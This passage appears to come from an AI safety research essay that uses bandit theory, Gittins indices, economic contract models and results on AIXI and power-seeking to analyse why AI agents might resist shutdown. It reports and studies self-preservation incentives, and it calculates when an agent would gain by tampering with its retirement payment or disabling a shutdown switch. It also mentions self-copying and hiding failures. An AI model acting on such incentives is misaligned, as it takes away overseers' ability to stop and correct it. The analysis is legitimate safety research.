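where Vᵢ(m) is the value of having task i alone with an offer of m. The right-hand side is a weighted average of these single-task values, with weights that add up to 1. For an agent considering task i, all the other tasks and the standing offer are together equivalent to a single random retirement payment of at least M.

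By the single-task Bellman equation, Vᵢ(m) is never less than the reward from one step of work plus the discounted expected value afterwards, and the two are equal whenever m is no higher than task i's indifference payment. The same inequality holds for the average, so one more step on any task is never worth more than Φ(M). If M is below the highest indifference payment, and i is the task that has it, then P is 1 at every m above that level, so the average puts no weight there. The inequality becomes an equality, so working on task i is optimal. If M is at least as high as every indifference payment, all the factors are 1 and Φ(M) = M, so retiring is optimal. Φ thus satisfies the Bellman equation for the whole problem, which has only one bounded solution.

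The proof relies on P staying fixed while the agent works on task i. The other tasks must not change state in the meantime, and what the agent learns about task i must not change what it expects from them. Wang weakens the independence condition a little by letting tasks depend on a shared history, as long as they are independent of each other once the agent knows that history.

Kleinberg shows that the index theorem is equivalent to a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an arm never changes how the agent ranks the existing ones. The condition looks more obvious than the theorem, but Kleinberg remarks that nobody knows a direct proof of it.

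### More projects, dearer retirement

The index theorem's consequences for shutdown are inferences, because the theorem was not designed to model shutdown. The main one is that the retirement payment must exceed the indifference payment of the agent's best remaining project, not the average across projects. Suppose each project's indifference payment is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10. The average is 5 however many projects there are, but the expected highest is 5 with one project, 9.1 with ten and 9.9 with a hundred. With many projects, a developer who based the payment on a typical one would set it much too low.

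Adding a project therefore never lowers the retirement payment the agent requires, and raises it only if the new project's index is above the current highest. Removing a project can lower the payment only if that project had the highest index. Without box 2, the agent would retire for 12 instead of 13, but removing box 1 instead would leave the payment at 13.

Extra tasks can delay retirement even when they don't change the payment needed to make the agent retire immediately. At γ = 0.9, an agent with one untried success-or-failure task and a standing offer of 6 has an even chance of retiring after one try, because it retires if that try fails. With ten such tasks, it retires only when none of them is worth continuing. That takes at least ten tries, and the chance that it retires after exactly ten, having failed once on each task, is 1 in 1,024.

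The gap V − M also grows with the number of projects, but each project adds less when the agent already has more of the others. Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, proves this property, called submodularity, for the optimal value as a function of the set of available projects. With a fallback of 10, box 1 adds 1 if it is the only box and 0.8 if the agent already has box 2.

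The combined value of the projects also has an upper limit, which is the highest indifference payment among them. This holds however many projects there are, because raising the payment never lowers Φ, and Φ equals the payment once the payment reaches that level. At γ = 0.9, an agent shut down without payment loses 5 if it has a single untried task and 7.0 if it has an unlimited supply of them. Having many projects therefore makes an agent resist shutdown more, but a large number of ordinary projects matters less than one with a very high index.

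In this model, a retirement payment affects when the agent stops but not which task it works on until then. The agent opens box 2 first whether the fallback is 0, 10 or 12.5. If real agents met the theorem's assumptions, developers could offer a retirement payment without distorting the work the agent does beforehand.

These results assume that the agent's list of projects is complete. Scully and Terenin describe extensions in which new tasks arrive at random or work on one task creates others. Versions of the index rule remain optimal there under certain conditions, but the rule can fail when tasks arrive in an arbitrary pattern. Suppose the agent has only box 1 and a fallback of 12.5, but knows that box 2 will arrive shortly and can wait without penalty. It should wait, even though the fallback is above the index of every box it has. An agent that expects to discover better projects may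 therefore refuse a payment that is better than anything it could work on today.

### Where the index rule breaks down

The indices can be badly misleading when tasks are correlated. Suppose that, in addition to the two boxes, the agent can run a test that costs 0.1 and reveals whether box 2 is full. The test produces no prize, so its index on its own is −0.1. With a fallback of 13.5, the index rule would have the agent retire. But running the test gives it a 1/5 chance of learning that it can pay 1 and collect 18. The test is therefore worth 1/5 × 17 + 4/5 × 13.5 − 0.1 = 14.1, so the agent should run it. It should retire at once only if the fallback is at least 16.5. Research consists largely of cheap experiments that inform expensive projects in this way, so retirement payments that developers calculated one project at a time could be far too low for an agent doing research.

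Index rules can still choose well among correlated options. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of a system that takes substantial resources to test, and each result changes the expected performance of similar settings. Scully and Terenin report experiments by Xie and colleagues in which an index rule matched or beat most rival methods. The rule accounted for correlations with past results but not for what a new test would reveal about other settings.

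An agent's attitude to uncertainty can also link its tasks. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2019) studies agents that do not know the true probabilities and guard against unfavourable ones. Caro and Gupta's earlier robust index values each task separately, assuming the worst case. It doesn't give the best worst-case plan for several tasks together, because an imagined adversary can choose the odds for one task after seeing the state of all the others. Cohen and Treetanthiploet prove that a robust index rule is optimal in a weaker sense. Separate task values are therefore a less reliable guide to when a cautious agent will stop.

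Another assumption is that a task does not change while the agent works on something else. Models that drop this assumption are called restless bandits, and they have no general solution. Fryer and Harms (2017), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, solve a special case with one risky arm and one safe arm. The risky arm becomes more rewarding while the agent uses it and less rewarding while the agent does not, as with schoolwork or looking for a job. They prove that the agent should still use the risky arm first and then switch to the safe arm for good. Using the risky arm early provides information sooner, keeps that arm's payoff from declining, and does not harm the safe arm.

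In an ordinary bandit, an agent's incentive to switch back from the safe arm stays constant while it remains there, but in Fryer and Harms's model that incentive weakens the longer it stays there. An AI agent whose projects go stale during a pause might similarly need a smaller and smaller payment to stay stopped. If its projects improve during the pause, for example because data keeps arriving, its reason to resume grows, and it would require a larger payment to retire for good. Fryer and Harms do not discuss AI, and their theorem does not cover projects that improve when neglected.

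The theorem also assumes that there is only one way to work on a task. When the agent can choose how to work, each task is its own decision process, called a superprocess. In Scully and Terenin's example, the agent may take a box without opening it first. Taking box 1 unseen is worth 7, and opening it with a fallback of α is worth 6 + α/2. The agent should take the box unseen if α is below 2, open it if α is between 2 and 12, and choose the fallback if α is above 12. So the payment affects how the agent works as well as when it stops.

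The index rule is still optimal if the tasks satisfy Whittle's condition. This condition requires that, in each state of a task, the same way of working on it is best for every retirement payment at which retiring isn't better. The optional-inspection boxes fail this condition, except when opening them costs so much that it is never worthwhile. Fu and colleagues proved that finding the best plan for many such boxes is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every case.

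The half of the theorem that concerns retirement still holds. Scully and Terenin point out that without Whittle's condition, the formula for the value of several tasks still gives an upper limit. When M is at least as high as every index, that limit is M, so the agent can't do better than retire. A choice of methods can upset the order in which the agent should work, but a payment above every index still makes it stop, provided the indices account for all the methods it could use.

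### When the agent can change the retirement option

Tasks in these models may be correlated, decay or offer several methods, but the agent cannot change the retirement option, and M stays the same whatever it does. By contrast, an agent that can alter its own off switch may be able to change what it receives when it stops, or whether anyone can stop it.

Tampering can't be treated as one more project with its own index, because it changes the safe arm, which the proof of the index rule requires to stay fixed. Suppose that the agent with two boxes and a fallback of 10 can give up 0.5 to raise the fallback to 14. Tampering earns no reward directly, so judged on its own it has a negative index, and the index rule would never choose it. Yet an agent that tampers and then retires gets 13.5, while the best plan without tampering is worth 11.4.

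Interfering with someone else's ability to stop the agent raises the same difficulty. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will shut the agent down before it can open a box or collect the fallback, leaving it with nothing. Its expected value then falls from 11.4 to 5.7. Disabling the shutdown switch earns nothing in itself but brings the expected value back to 11.4, so the agent would give up as much as 5.7 to do it.

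Whittle's formula shows how the number of projects affects these incentives. The agent gains from a higher retirement payment only if it ends up retiring. With a payment of 10, the probability that it retires is 1 if it has no boxes, 0.8 if it has only box 2, and 0.4 if it has both. Raising the payment by 1 would therefore be worth 1, 0.8 and 0.4 to the agent, respectively. An agent with more projects thus has less reason to tamper with the payment, but more reason to stop others from shutting it down without one.

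Bandit theory can handle some kinds of forced ending. *Optimal activation of halting multi-armed bandit models* (Cowan, Katehakis and Ross, 2023) shows that an index rule is still optimal when each step of work on a project has some chance of ending the whole process. For projects with a steady reward and a steady risk, the index is the reward per step divided by the chance of halting. A project with a reward of 1 and a 10% risk has an index of 10, and one with a reward of 2 and a 30% risk has an index of 6.7, so the agent prefers the first. Similarly, an agent might choose less rewarding work because it is less likely to get the agent switched off. But the risk in this model comes only from the project the agent is working on, while the other projects stay frozen. The agent has no action that lowers the risk of all its projects at once, as disabling an off switch would.

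To represent tampering, a model has to include the condition of the switch in the state of the whole problem, and the agent can then no longer value its tasks one by one. A developer also can't always prevent tampering by offering a larger payment. With the two boxes, a payment above 13 is enough to get an agent to retire if it can't change the offer. But if the agent can pay 0.5 to double a payment of M, it gains M − 0.5 by tampering before it retires, so a higher payment gives it more reason to tamper.

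## A search that may never succeed, and contracts that end it on time

In the earlier examples, a bad result told the agent something definite, such as that a box was empty or a try had failed. Research often gives no such result. In the search for a new drug, for example, each month without a discovery makes it a little less likely that there is anything to find. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) gave economists their standard model of this kind of search. The model shows when a searcher should give up, and economists later used it to work out how an employer can stop a searcher who would rather go on. A developer who wants an AI agent to stop faces a similar problem.

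### How long to keep looking

Time is continuous, and an agent chooses at each moment between a safe arm with income s and a risky project that is either good or worthless. A good project produces successes at random times, on average λ per unit of time, and its average income g is higher than s. A worthless project produces nothing, so a single success proves that the project is good, and the agent then stays with it permanently. A reward that arrives after time t counts for e^(−rt) of its face value, where r is the discount rate.

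Let p be the agent's belief that the project is good. Searching for time t without success multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(−λt), where 1/λ is the average wait for a success from a good project. Starting from ½, the belief falls to 0.27 after one such wait, 0.12 after two and 0.05 after three.

Searching a moment longer costs the agent s − pg per unit of time, which is the safe income minus what it expects from the project. In return, it has a success at rate pλ, and a success replaces s for ever with g for ever, a gain of (g − s)/r. The agent should stop when the cost has risen to match the expected gain:

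s − pg = pλ(g − s)/r

Writing μ for r/λ and solving for p gives the stopping belief:

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

This calculation covers only the next moment, but it is exact. At p*, another moment without success would lower the belief further and the agent would stop anyway, so there is no later search to account for. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, use an equivalent condition called smooth pasting, which requires the value of searching to meet the value of stopping without a kink.

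The ratio μ measures impatience relative to the speed at which news arrives. If μ is 1, a reward delayed by one average wait loses 63% of its value, and if μ is 0.1, it loses about 10%. The table uses g = 2, s = 1 and a starting belief of ½. Search times are in average waits, and the gap V − M is in units of the safe income from one average wait. The gap is calculated for an agent that keeps its safe income if someone stops it.

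| μ | Stopping belief | Longest search without success | Chance of abandoning a good project | V − M at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic agent | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.4 | 9% | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1% | 47 |

A very patient agent hardly ever gives up on a good project, but it gives up on a worthless one fairly soon, because each further wait without success cuts the odds that the project is good by the same factor. Making the agent ten times as patient adds at most 2.3 average waits to its search, but its potential loss from an interruption grows much faster. If shutdown also took away the safe income, the gaps in the last three rows would rise by a further 1, 10 and 100.

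The gap also changes during the search. With μ at 0.1, it falls from 3.6 to 1.2 after one average wait without success and to 0.08 after two. It reaches zero when the agent gives up. A success at any point raises it to 10. We can infer from the model that an agent would resist shutdown least towards the end of a long fruitless search and most just after its first success.

### When silence is good news

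Hörner and Skrzypacz also describe the opposite case, in which the news is mainly bad. Only a bad project causes damaging breakdowns, which happen at random times, so each day without one makes the agent more confident that the project is good. Once the agent has started, it continues forever unless a breakdown occurs.

An agent in this position has more to lose from shutdown the longer it runs without trouble. Of two agents with the same uneventful record, one can therefore be about to retire while the other is further from retiring than ever. To predict how an agent will react to a shutdown request, a developer would need to know whether the agent is waiting for good news or bad news.

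### Several searchers with one project

Keller and colleagues were mainly interested in several players who face the same unknown project and see each other's results. If n players maximise their combined income, each should search until the belief falls to

μs / ((μ + n)(g − s) + μs)

which is the stopping belief of a single agent n times as patient. Ten players with μ = 1 would go on until the belief reached 0.08, whereas one alone would stop at 0.33. If each player cares only about its own income, the extra persistence disappears. Each would like the others to do the costly searching, and in the equilibria that Keller and colleagues analyse, with finitely many switches between the arms, nobody searches below the single-agent belief.

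Developers can run many copies of an AI agent at once. In the model, if the copies share their findings and care about their joint reward, the group would give up later than any copy would alone, even though no copy has become more patient. Rewarding each copy only for its own results would remove this effect, but it would also prevent some useful searching.

### Deadlines for a searcher who wants to go on

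Economists call the party that pays for the work the principal. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies an agent who values successes more than the principal does and so wants to search for longer. Only the agent knows how promising the project looked at the start. The principal can't use payments and can only restrict what the agent does.

Asking the agent for its belief would not help, because it could lie without penalty and an optimistic answer would give it more time. Guo proves that the best mechanism is a cutoff rule. The principal keeps its own belief, updates it on the agent's public record, and makes the agent switch to the safe arm when this belief falls below the cutoff. Until then, the agent may do as it likes. The rule works as a deadline, which Guo calls "sliding" because a success moves it later.

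The following numbers, which are not Guo's, illustrate the result in the exponential bandit. With μ = 1 and s = 1, suppose a good project is worth 2 per unit of time to the principal and 3 to the agent. The principal wants to end the search when the belief that the project is good falls to 1/3, while the agent wants to continue until it falls to 1/5. The principal sets a deadline of 1.39 times the average wait.

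| Agent's starting belief | Principal's preferred search | Agent's preferred search | Actual search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2/3 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| 4/5 | 2.08 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

The deadline never affects the two more pessimistic agents, who search for longer than the principal would like. It stops the third at the right time and the most optimistic one too soon. In Guo's general result, too, pessimistic agents over-experiment and the most optimistic under-experiment. A longer deadline would help with the most optimistic agents but give the third too much time, so the best deadline depends on how common each starting belief is.

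To use this instrument, the principal must know whether the agent is working on the project, whether the project has succeeded, and roughly how widely starting beliefs can range. It does not need to know the agent's current belief. But a deadline doesn't make the agent want to stop. In the example, the most optimistic agent still gives the project an even chance when its time runs out, and would give up 0.56 of the safe income from an average wait in order to continue. Guo's principal can enforce the deadline even when the agent wants to continue.

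### Paying for results until a set date

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, consider an agent with the opposite inclination. The agent gets nothing from success itself and each period of work costs it c, so it would not search at all without payment. A success is worth 1 to the principal and ends the project. The principal cannot observe the agent's effort or its ability, which is its chance of success in one period of work on a good project.

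The efficient plan is to continue as long as the chance of success in the next period is at least c. If c is 0.1 and the starting belief is ½, an agent with an ability of 0.25 should try for at most two periods, one with 0.5 for at most three, and one with 0.9 for only one. A more capable agent should sometimes give up sooner because, although greater ability makes each try more valuable, it also makes each failure stronger evidence that the search will never succeed.

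Patience has no effect on this stopping time, as Halac and colleagues point out. A success pays once and ends the task, and the chance of success only falls, so if another try isn't worth the effort now, it never will be. In the model of Keller and colleagues, by contrast, a success opens up a stream of income that a patient agent values highly. This suggests that rewarding an AI agent once for a finished task, instead of for ever after, could weaken the link between patience and persistence. The effect would be smaller for an agent with other tasks waiting, because finishing one sooner lets it start the next.

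The principal can get the efficient result if either the agent's ability or its effort is hidden, but not both. If the principal knows the agent's ability, it can in effect sell the project to the agent, who pays a fee at the start and receives the full value of any success. If the principal can observe effort, it can pay the agent c for each period of work up to the efficient date.

When both are hidden, a more able agent can profit by posing as a less able one. The principal makes this less tempting by shortening the contract meant for the less able agent, whose search then typically ends too early. The more able agent still searches for the efficient length of time.

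In one version of the contract, the agent receives a payment at the start and then pays a penalty for each period without success. Suppose the less able agent has an ability of 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, and the principal lets it search for two periods. The optimal penalties are 0.08 for the first period and 0.93 for the second, provided the able agent's efficient search is longer, as it is here for an ability of 0.5. In the last period, work has about a 0.107 chance of success, so it reduces the expected penalty by 0.107 × 0.93 = 0.1, which equals the cost of the work. An equivalent contract charges a fee at the start and pays a bonus for success that rises over time.

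After the final date, the agent has no reason to continue, because work still costs c and success no longer earns a payment. It stops willingly, so nobody has to enforce the date. This is a large advantage over Guo's deadline, but it comes entirely from the assumption that the agent cares only about the payments. Whether such a date would stop an AI agent therefore depends on whether training has made it care about its reward or about the success itself.

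The principal must also keep to the deadline. A less able agent often reaches it while the project is still worth continuing, so both parties could gain from an extension. Halac and colleagues assume that the principal can commit in advance to refusing one. Developers who habitually extend promising tasks have not set a real deadline, and an agent that has learned this would plan for extensions.

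### Paying the searcher to quit

A payment for quitting can correct what a deadline gets wrong. Take Guo's kind of agent again, with the numbers in the second table. Suppose the principal offers, at any time, a lump sum equal to a perpetual income of 0.5. Quitting is now worth 1.5 per unit of time to the agent instead of 1, and its stopping belief becomes

1.5 / (2 × 1.5 + 1.5) = 1/3

which is the principal's own. All four agents in the table then stop exactly when the principal would like, because each acts on what it privately believes. (This ignores the cost of the payment, which might make the principal offer less.) Fryer and Harms prove that the same effect holds for tasks that improve with use. Subsidising the safe arm there also enlarges the set of situations in which the agent prefers it.

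To set the payment, the principal has to know how much the agent values success and safe income, and how patient it is. If the principal underestimates how much the agent values success, the payment will be too small and the agent will search for too long. A deadline requires less knowledge of the agent's preferences but more observation of its actions.

Zhang and Zhu's *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (2019) treats such payments more generally. The agent has private information that changes over time and may leave in any period before a final date. One of the principal's payments depends only on when the agent leaves, and can be a fee that discourages leaving early or a reward that encourages it. Under certain conditions, the agent leaves when its private information crosses a threshold that varies over time. Once the principal has chosen the thresholds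 and the rest of the mechanism, the schedule of these exit payments is fixed except for a constant. The principal can thus influence when the agent leaves without knowing its current information, but must know how that information tends to evolve.

Severance can also encourage people to take risks. The economist Gustavo Manso argued in 2011 that contracts meant to motivate innovation should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay well for long-run success. A generous payment on dismissal can help do this, because the manager loses less if an experiment fails. The payment described above is available from the start, so it competes with the search and shortens it, whereas a payment that the agent gets only after trying and failing makes it more willing to begin. A developer who wanted an agent to stop readily could therefore get the opposite result by paying only for failed attempts.

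Payments also create problems when only the agent can tell how the search is going. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, study a principal who wants a forecaster to gather as much evidence as possible. The forecaster can secretly stop working and can hide what it finds. In the contracts that produce the most effort, the reward for having found nothing falls over time. If that reward rose, the forecaster could profit by doing no work and lying about it. A payment for quitting that grew the longer the agent stayed would probably have a similar flaw, because an agent that expected the project to fail would have a reason to wait for a larger payment.

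### Where people stop

In *Exploration versus exploitation*, Hudja and Woods (2024) compared human behaviour with the single-agent model in a laboratory experiment. They varied the starting belief, the safe payment and the discount factor, which they implemented as a random chance that the game would end. Subjects responded to all three in the direction the theory predicts, but they responded too weakly to the starting belief and the safe payment, and they typically gave up too early.

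*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) describes a related experiment in Sydney, in which 100 people each played six games in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 per second. The risky arm had an even chance of being good, in which case it paid 2,500 every 100 seconds on average. Games ended at random, after 120 seconds on average. A myopic player would abandon the risky arm when their belief that it was good fell to 0.4, after about 41 seconds without success, while an optimal player would continue until it fell to 0.233, after about 119 seconds.

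In the control groups, each player had a separate risky arm, so each faced the single-agent problem. Before their first success or the end of the game, players in groups of two spent 81.8% of the time on the risky arm, against a prediction of 82.0%. In groups of three, they spent 83.9%, against 85.3%. These averages are close to the predictions, but they don't show that individuals stopped at a belief of 0.233. Some games ended after as little as 32 seconds, before even the optimal player would have stopped searching, and in an average, players who stopped too early can offset those who stopped too late.

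When all members of a group shared one unknown arm, the figures fell to 59.4% and 53.9%. Some decline was to be expected, since a group learns faster than one person. But players also searched less at beliefs where a lone player should still search, which Hoelzemann and Klein interpret as free-riding.

Researchers disagree about why people give up early. In the doctoral thesis *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, Hudja fitted a statistical model to data from a single-agent experiment and concluded that risk aversion seemed to contribute. Hudja and Woods later found that neither risk aversion nor the random ending was the cause, and suggested that people have mistaken beliefs about exploring. In a separate experiment in the thesis, groups voting on whether to continue a reform also stopped early. Additional treatments in that experiment made risk aversion and faulty updating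 of beliefs unlikely explanations.

The tendency may not be general. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* reports that the pattern reversed in Hudja and Woods (2024), where people choosing among several unknown options tended to explore too much. The survey also mentions an experiment in which some subjects disliked having an option blocked. In the bandit model, losing an option matters only if the agent might have used it.

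These findings are a reason to be cautious about applying experience with employees to AI agents. If people tend to abandon a single uncertain project early, fairly weak incentives may be enough to make employees stop. An agent trained to maximise expected reward more accurately than people do would search for longer and need a stronger incentive to stop.

### What changes when the searcher is an AI agent

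The stopping belief carries over to agent shutdown most easily, because it depends only on rewards, patience and the odds of success. The contracts depend on much more, and they come from papers about people and firms.

Employment contracts pay in money, which nearly everyone wants and can spend on whatever they like. Nobody has established that an AI agent wants anything comparable. Halac and colleagues also assume the agent can pay the starting fee and the penalties, though they relax this assumption in an extension. An AI agent has no savings for a developer to collect. A developer could subtract from its reward instead, but that changes the agent's objective, which an employer can't do to an employee.

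A court can make an employer honour a severance agreement, but no court would do so for an AI agent, which would have to rely on the developer's record or on what its training has led it to expect. Deadlines seem easier to enforce against software than against people because the developer controls the computers, but only while the agent can't copy itself elsewhere or tamper with the timer. None of these economic models includes either action.

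The contracts also require everyone to agree on what counts as success. This is reasonable for a program that must pass fixed tests or a proof that a computer can check. It is much less reasonable for open-ended research, where the agent may be the first to know that a line of work has failed and may have reasons to hide it.

In other respects a developer is better placed than an employer. An employer must offer a contract that the employee will accept, while a developer can just assign the task. Much of the inefficiency in the model of Halac and colleagues arises because the principal can't tell an able agent from a less able one. A developer can run the same agent many times on projects whose outcomes are known, and measure how often it succeeds and how long it persists when there is nothing to find. These measurements are a good guide only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as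 in real work.

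## What being switched off is worth: reward scales and arbitrary goals

Unlike an employer who offers severance pay, developers of learning agents often don't decide what the agent gets for stopping. The value of being off to the agent, M in our notation, then depends on how the software happens to represent the end of the agent's activity.

### Death as a payoff of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examined this hidden value in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent learner, which no computer could run exactly. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It initially gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, with more for simpler ones, and updates these probabilities as percepts arrive. It chooses the actions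 with the highest expected discounted reward.

Some of those programs stop producing percepts at some point, and no general method can exclude them all in advance. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the estimated chance of death is 3%. Death here means that the agent receives no further percepts. It also takes no further actions, because AIXI picks each action in response to its history up to the latest percept.

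One can also define death as an absorbing state, in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions lead to the same behaviour if the reward in that state is 0. For any environment with a shortfall, they build a twin in which the missing probability leads to the death state instead. Every history in which the agent is still alive has the same probability and rewards in both environments. The twin also has histories that continue in the death state, but these add no reward, so every policy is worth the same in both. AIXI acts as if M were 0, although its design does not include that number.

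Whether an agent prefers death, which is worth 0, depends on the other rewards. Suppose the agent knows its environment and one action is certain to kill it. If rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than 0, it avoids the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, it chooses the fatal action, because 0 is the most it can get. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

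However, positive rewards do not make an agent avoid every risk of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which a safe action earns a reward of 1 per step. A risky action earns 2, but half the time the environment ends before the agent receives it. The first reward counts for ½, the next for ¼, and so on. Always playing safe is then worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth ⅔, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves them positive, at 0.4 and 1.4. But playing safe is then worth only 0.4 and taking the risk about 0.47, so the agent takes an even chance of death at every step.

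Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the shortfall has anything to do with death, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. It may only reflect ignorance, because some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. This is a good reason not to treat AIXI's shortfall as a forecast of shutdown, but it does not affect the results about an absorbing state with a reward of 0. Many practical learning programs also use such a state to represent the end of a task.

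### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same constant to every reward often makes no difference to what an agent should do. It makes a difference when the agent can influence how long it runs:

- An agent must work for three steps, on a job that pays 2 per step or one that pays 1. The totals are 6 and 3. Subtract 2 from every reward and they become 0 and −3, so the same job is still better.
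- An agent earns 1 per step and can stop after one step or after three, with nothing afterwards. The totals are 1 and 3. Subtract 2 from every reward and they become −1 and −3, so the agent should now stop early.

Adding a constant c to the reward for each step the agent runs changes a plan's value by c times the plan's discounted running time. Plans that run equally long all change by the same amount, but longer plans gain more from a positive constant and lose more from a negative one. The gap V − M therefore changes if the constant applies only while the agent is running. If the designer also adds it to every step the agent spends switched off, V and M both change by c/(1 − γ) and the gap stays the same.

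The Gittins index is a fair charge per step. If an agent gets nothing for retiring, the index is therefore the largest constant that a designer can subtract from every reward without making the agent prefer to stop.

Programmers have shifted rewards in this way by accident. In imitation learning, a program infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains an agent on it. According to *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such programs, many implementations wrongly assign zero value to terminal states. One of its tests has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode early. All rewards are +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A program biased towards ending early does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

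*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes these tendencies as survival bias and termination bias. One existing remedy is to learn a reward for the terminal state explicitly, but this can fail if an episode can end in several ways and only some of them mean that the agent has completed its task. An AI agent that people can switch off may stop because it has finished or because someone interrupted it, so a designer would need to set a separate value for each outcome.

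*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) explains that the terminal value is usually set to zero because the program has no information about what happens after termination. It proposes deliberately underestimating that value, whatever the reward scale. This may help when an early end means failure, but in an agent that people need to be able to stop, it would lower M, the value of stopping, and give the agent more reason to resist.

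### What an agent learns from surviving

An agent can also be wrong about how likely it is to die. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, which differ only in whether its environment is safe or carries a 10% risk of death per step. The probability it gives the safe hypothesis rises to 74% after it survives 10 steps, 89% after 20 and 99.5% after 50. Only the agent's own death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that.

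Martin and colleagues prove that whenever AIXI survives a risky step, it shifts belief from the true, risky environment to an otherwise identical safe one. Its estimated risk of death on the path it follows tends to zero, even if the true risk never changes. The reasoning is sound, since only about 0.5% of agents facing a 10% risk of death at each step would survive 50 steps. But the few that do will be almost certain they are safe when they are not.

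Suppose the agent in the example earns 1 per step, has γ = 0.99 and gets nothing once it is off. It initially expects about 55 from carrying on, the average of 100 if it is safe and 9 if it is not. After 50 steps without interruption it expects 99.5, so it would give up nearly twice as much to avoid a shutdown that someone has just announced. Over the same period, the gain from removing all risk of shutdown in advance falls from about 45 to 0.5, because the agent now believes there is little risk. A long-running agent might therefore take few precautions against shutdown and still resist strongly when a request arrives.

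AIXI grows confident only about the safety of actions it takes. If jumping off a cliff would kill it and staying put is safe, it never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is safe. Similarly, an agent that has never tampered with its off switch can't learn from its survival what would happen if it did. An agent that has tampered without consequences becomes more confident that it can do so again.

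### How many goals favour staying on

So far, the designer's reward scale has determined whether the agent has an incentive to stay on. But much of the concern about shutdown involves agents whose goals nobody deliberately chose. For these agents, we can ask how many possible goals make being off the best outcome.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) keep the environment fixed and vary the rewards. Being off is a state with its own reward per step, which can be high or low like any other state's. Like some other states, it is a resting state, meaning the agent can stay in it for ever. A very patient agent maximises only its long-run average reward, so the rewards it receives on the way to a resting state don't affect its choice.

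In the simplest case, the agent can reach the off state and n other resting states, and all n + 1 rewards come independently from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best for 1 in n + 1 goals. With nine alternatives this is 10% of goals, and with 99 it is 1%.

The argument works without a probability distribution. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 2 and −1, can be assigned to the off state and two other resting states, A and B, in six ways. The off state gets the highest reward in two of these assignments. In either one, swapping the off state's reward with A's makes A the best state, and swapping it with B's makes B the best. Each goal that favours being off therefore corresponds to two that do not.

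Turner and colleagues extend this to larger environments. If the options in one part of an environment include a relabelled copy of those in another part, then swapping the labels turns every goal that favours the smaller part into one that favours the larger. So among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards, at least as many favour the larger part as the smaller. A very patient agent therefore tends not to end up in any particular resting state. It might pass through an ordinary one on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave the off state, so it tends to avoid that state altogether. In Pac-Man, for example, the "game over" screen is one inescapable state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual score.

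Patience contributes to this result. The small environment from the first section has two rooms and a shutdown state. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for a third of goals when the agent cares only about the next step. For a very patient agent, the figure is about 24%, because the rooms contain more places to settle.

Counting goals gives the sign of V − M but not its size. Turner and colleagues' definition of power can be used to estimate the size. Power is roughly the best reward per step an agent can expect from a given state onwards, averaged over all goals. With uniform rewards, the off state has a power of ½, and a state from which the agent can go straight to any of nine resting states has a power of 0.9. At γ = 0.99, switching off an agent there would lose it about 40 in discounted reward on average.

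Almost none of these goals would satisfy Thornley's second condition, because it requires V to equal M, which has probability zero when rewards are drawn from a continuous range. An agent indifferent to its off switch is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Counting states

The fraction of goals that favour shutdown depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad's other paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once the agent enters Dreamland, it can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 resting states and the rest of the world has 10, then by the same argument 90% of goals favour entering Dreamland.

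If this argument were sound, developers could solve the problem by giving agents a Dreamland. If it is unsound, presumably because an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, then the raw number of states never mattered. The relevant number is how many outcomes differ in ways the agent cares about, which depends on its goals. This is a serious problem for using 1/(n + 1) as a forecast. The swapping argument is still valid, but it doesn't determine how many states to count.

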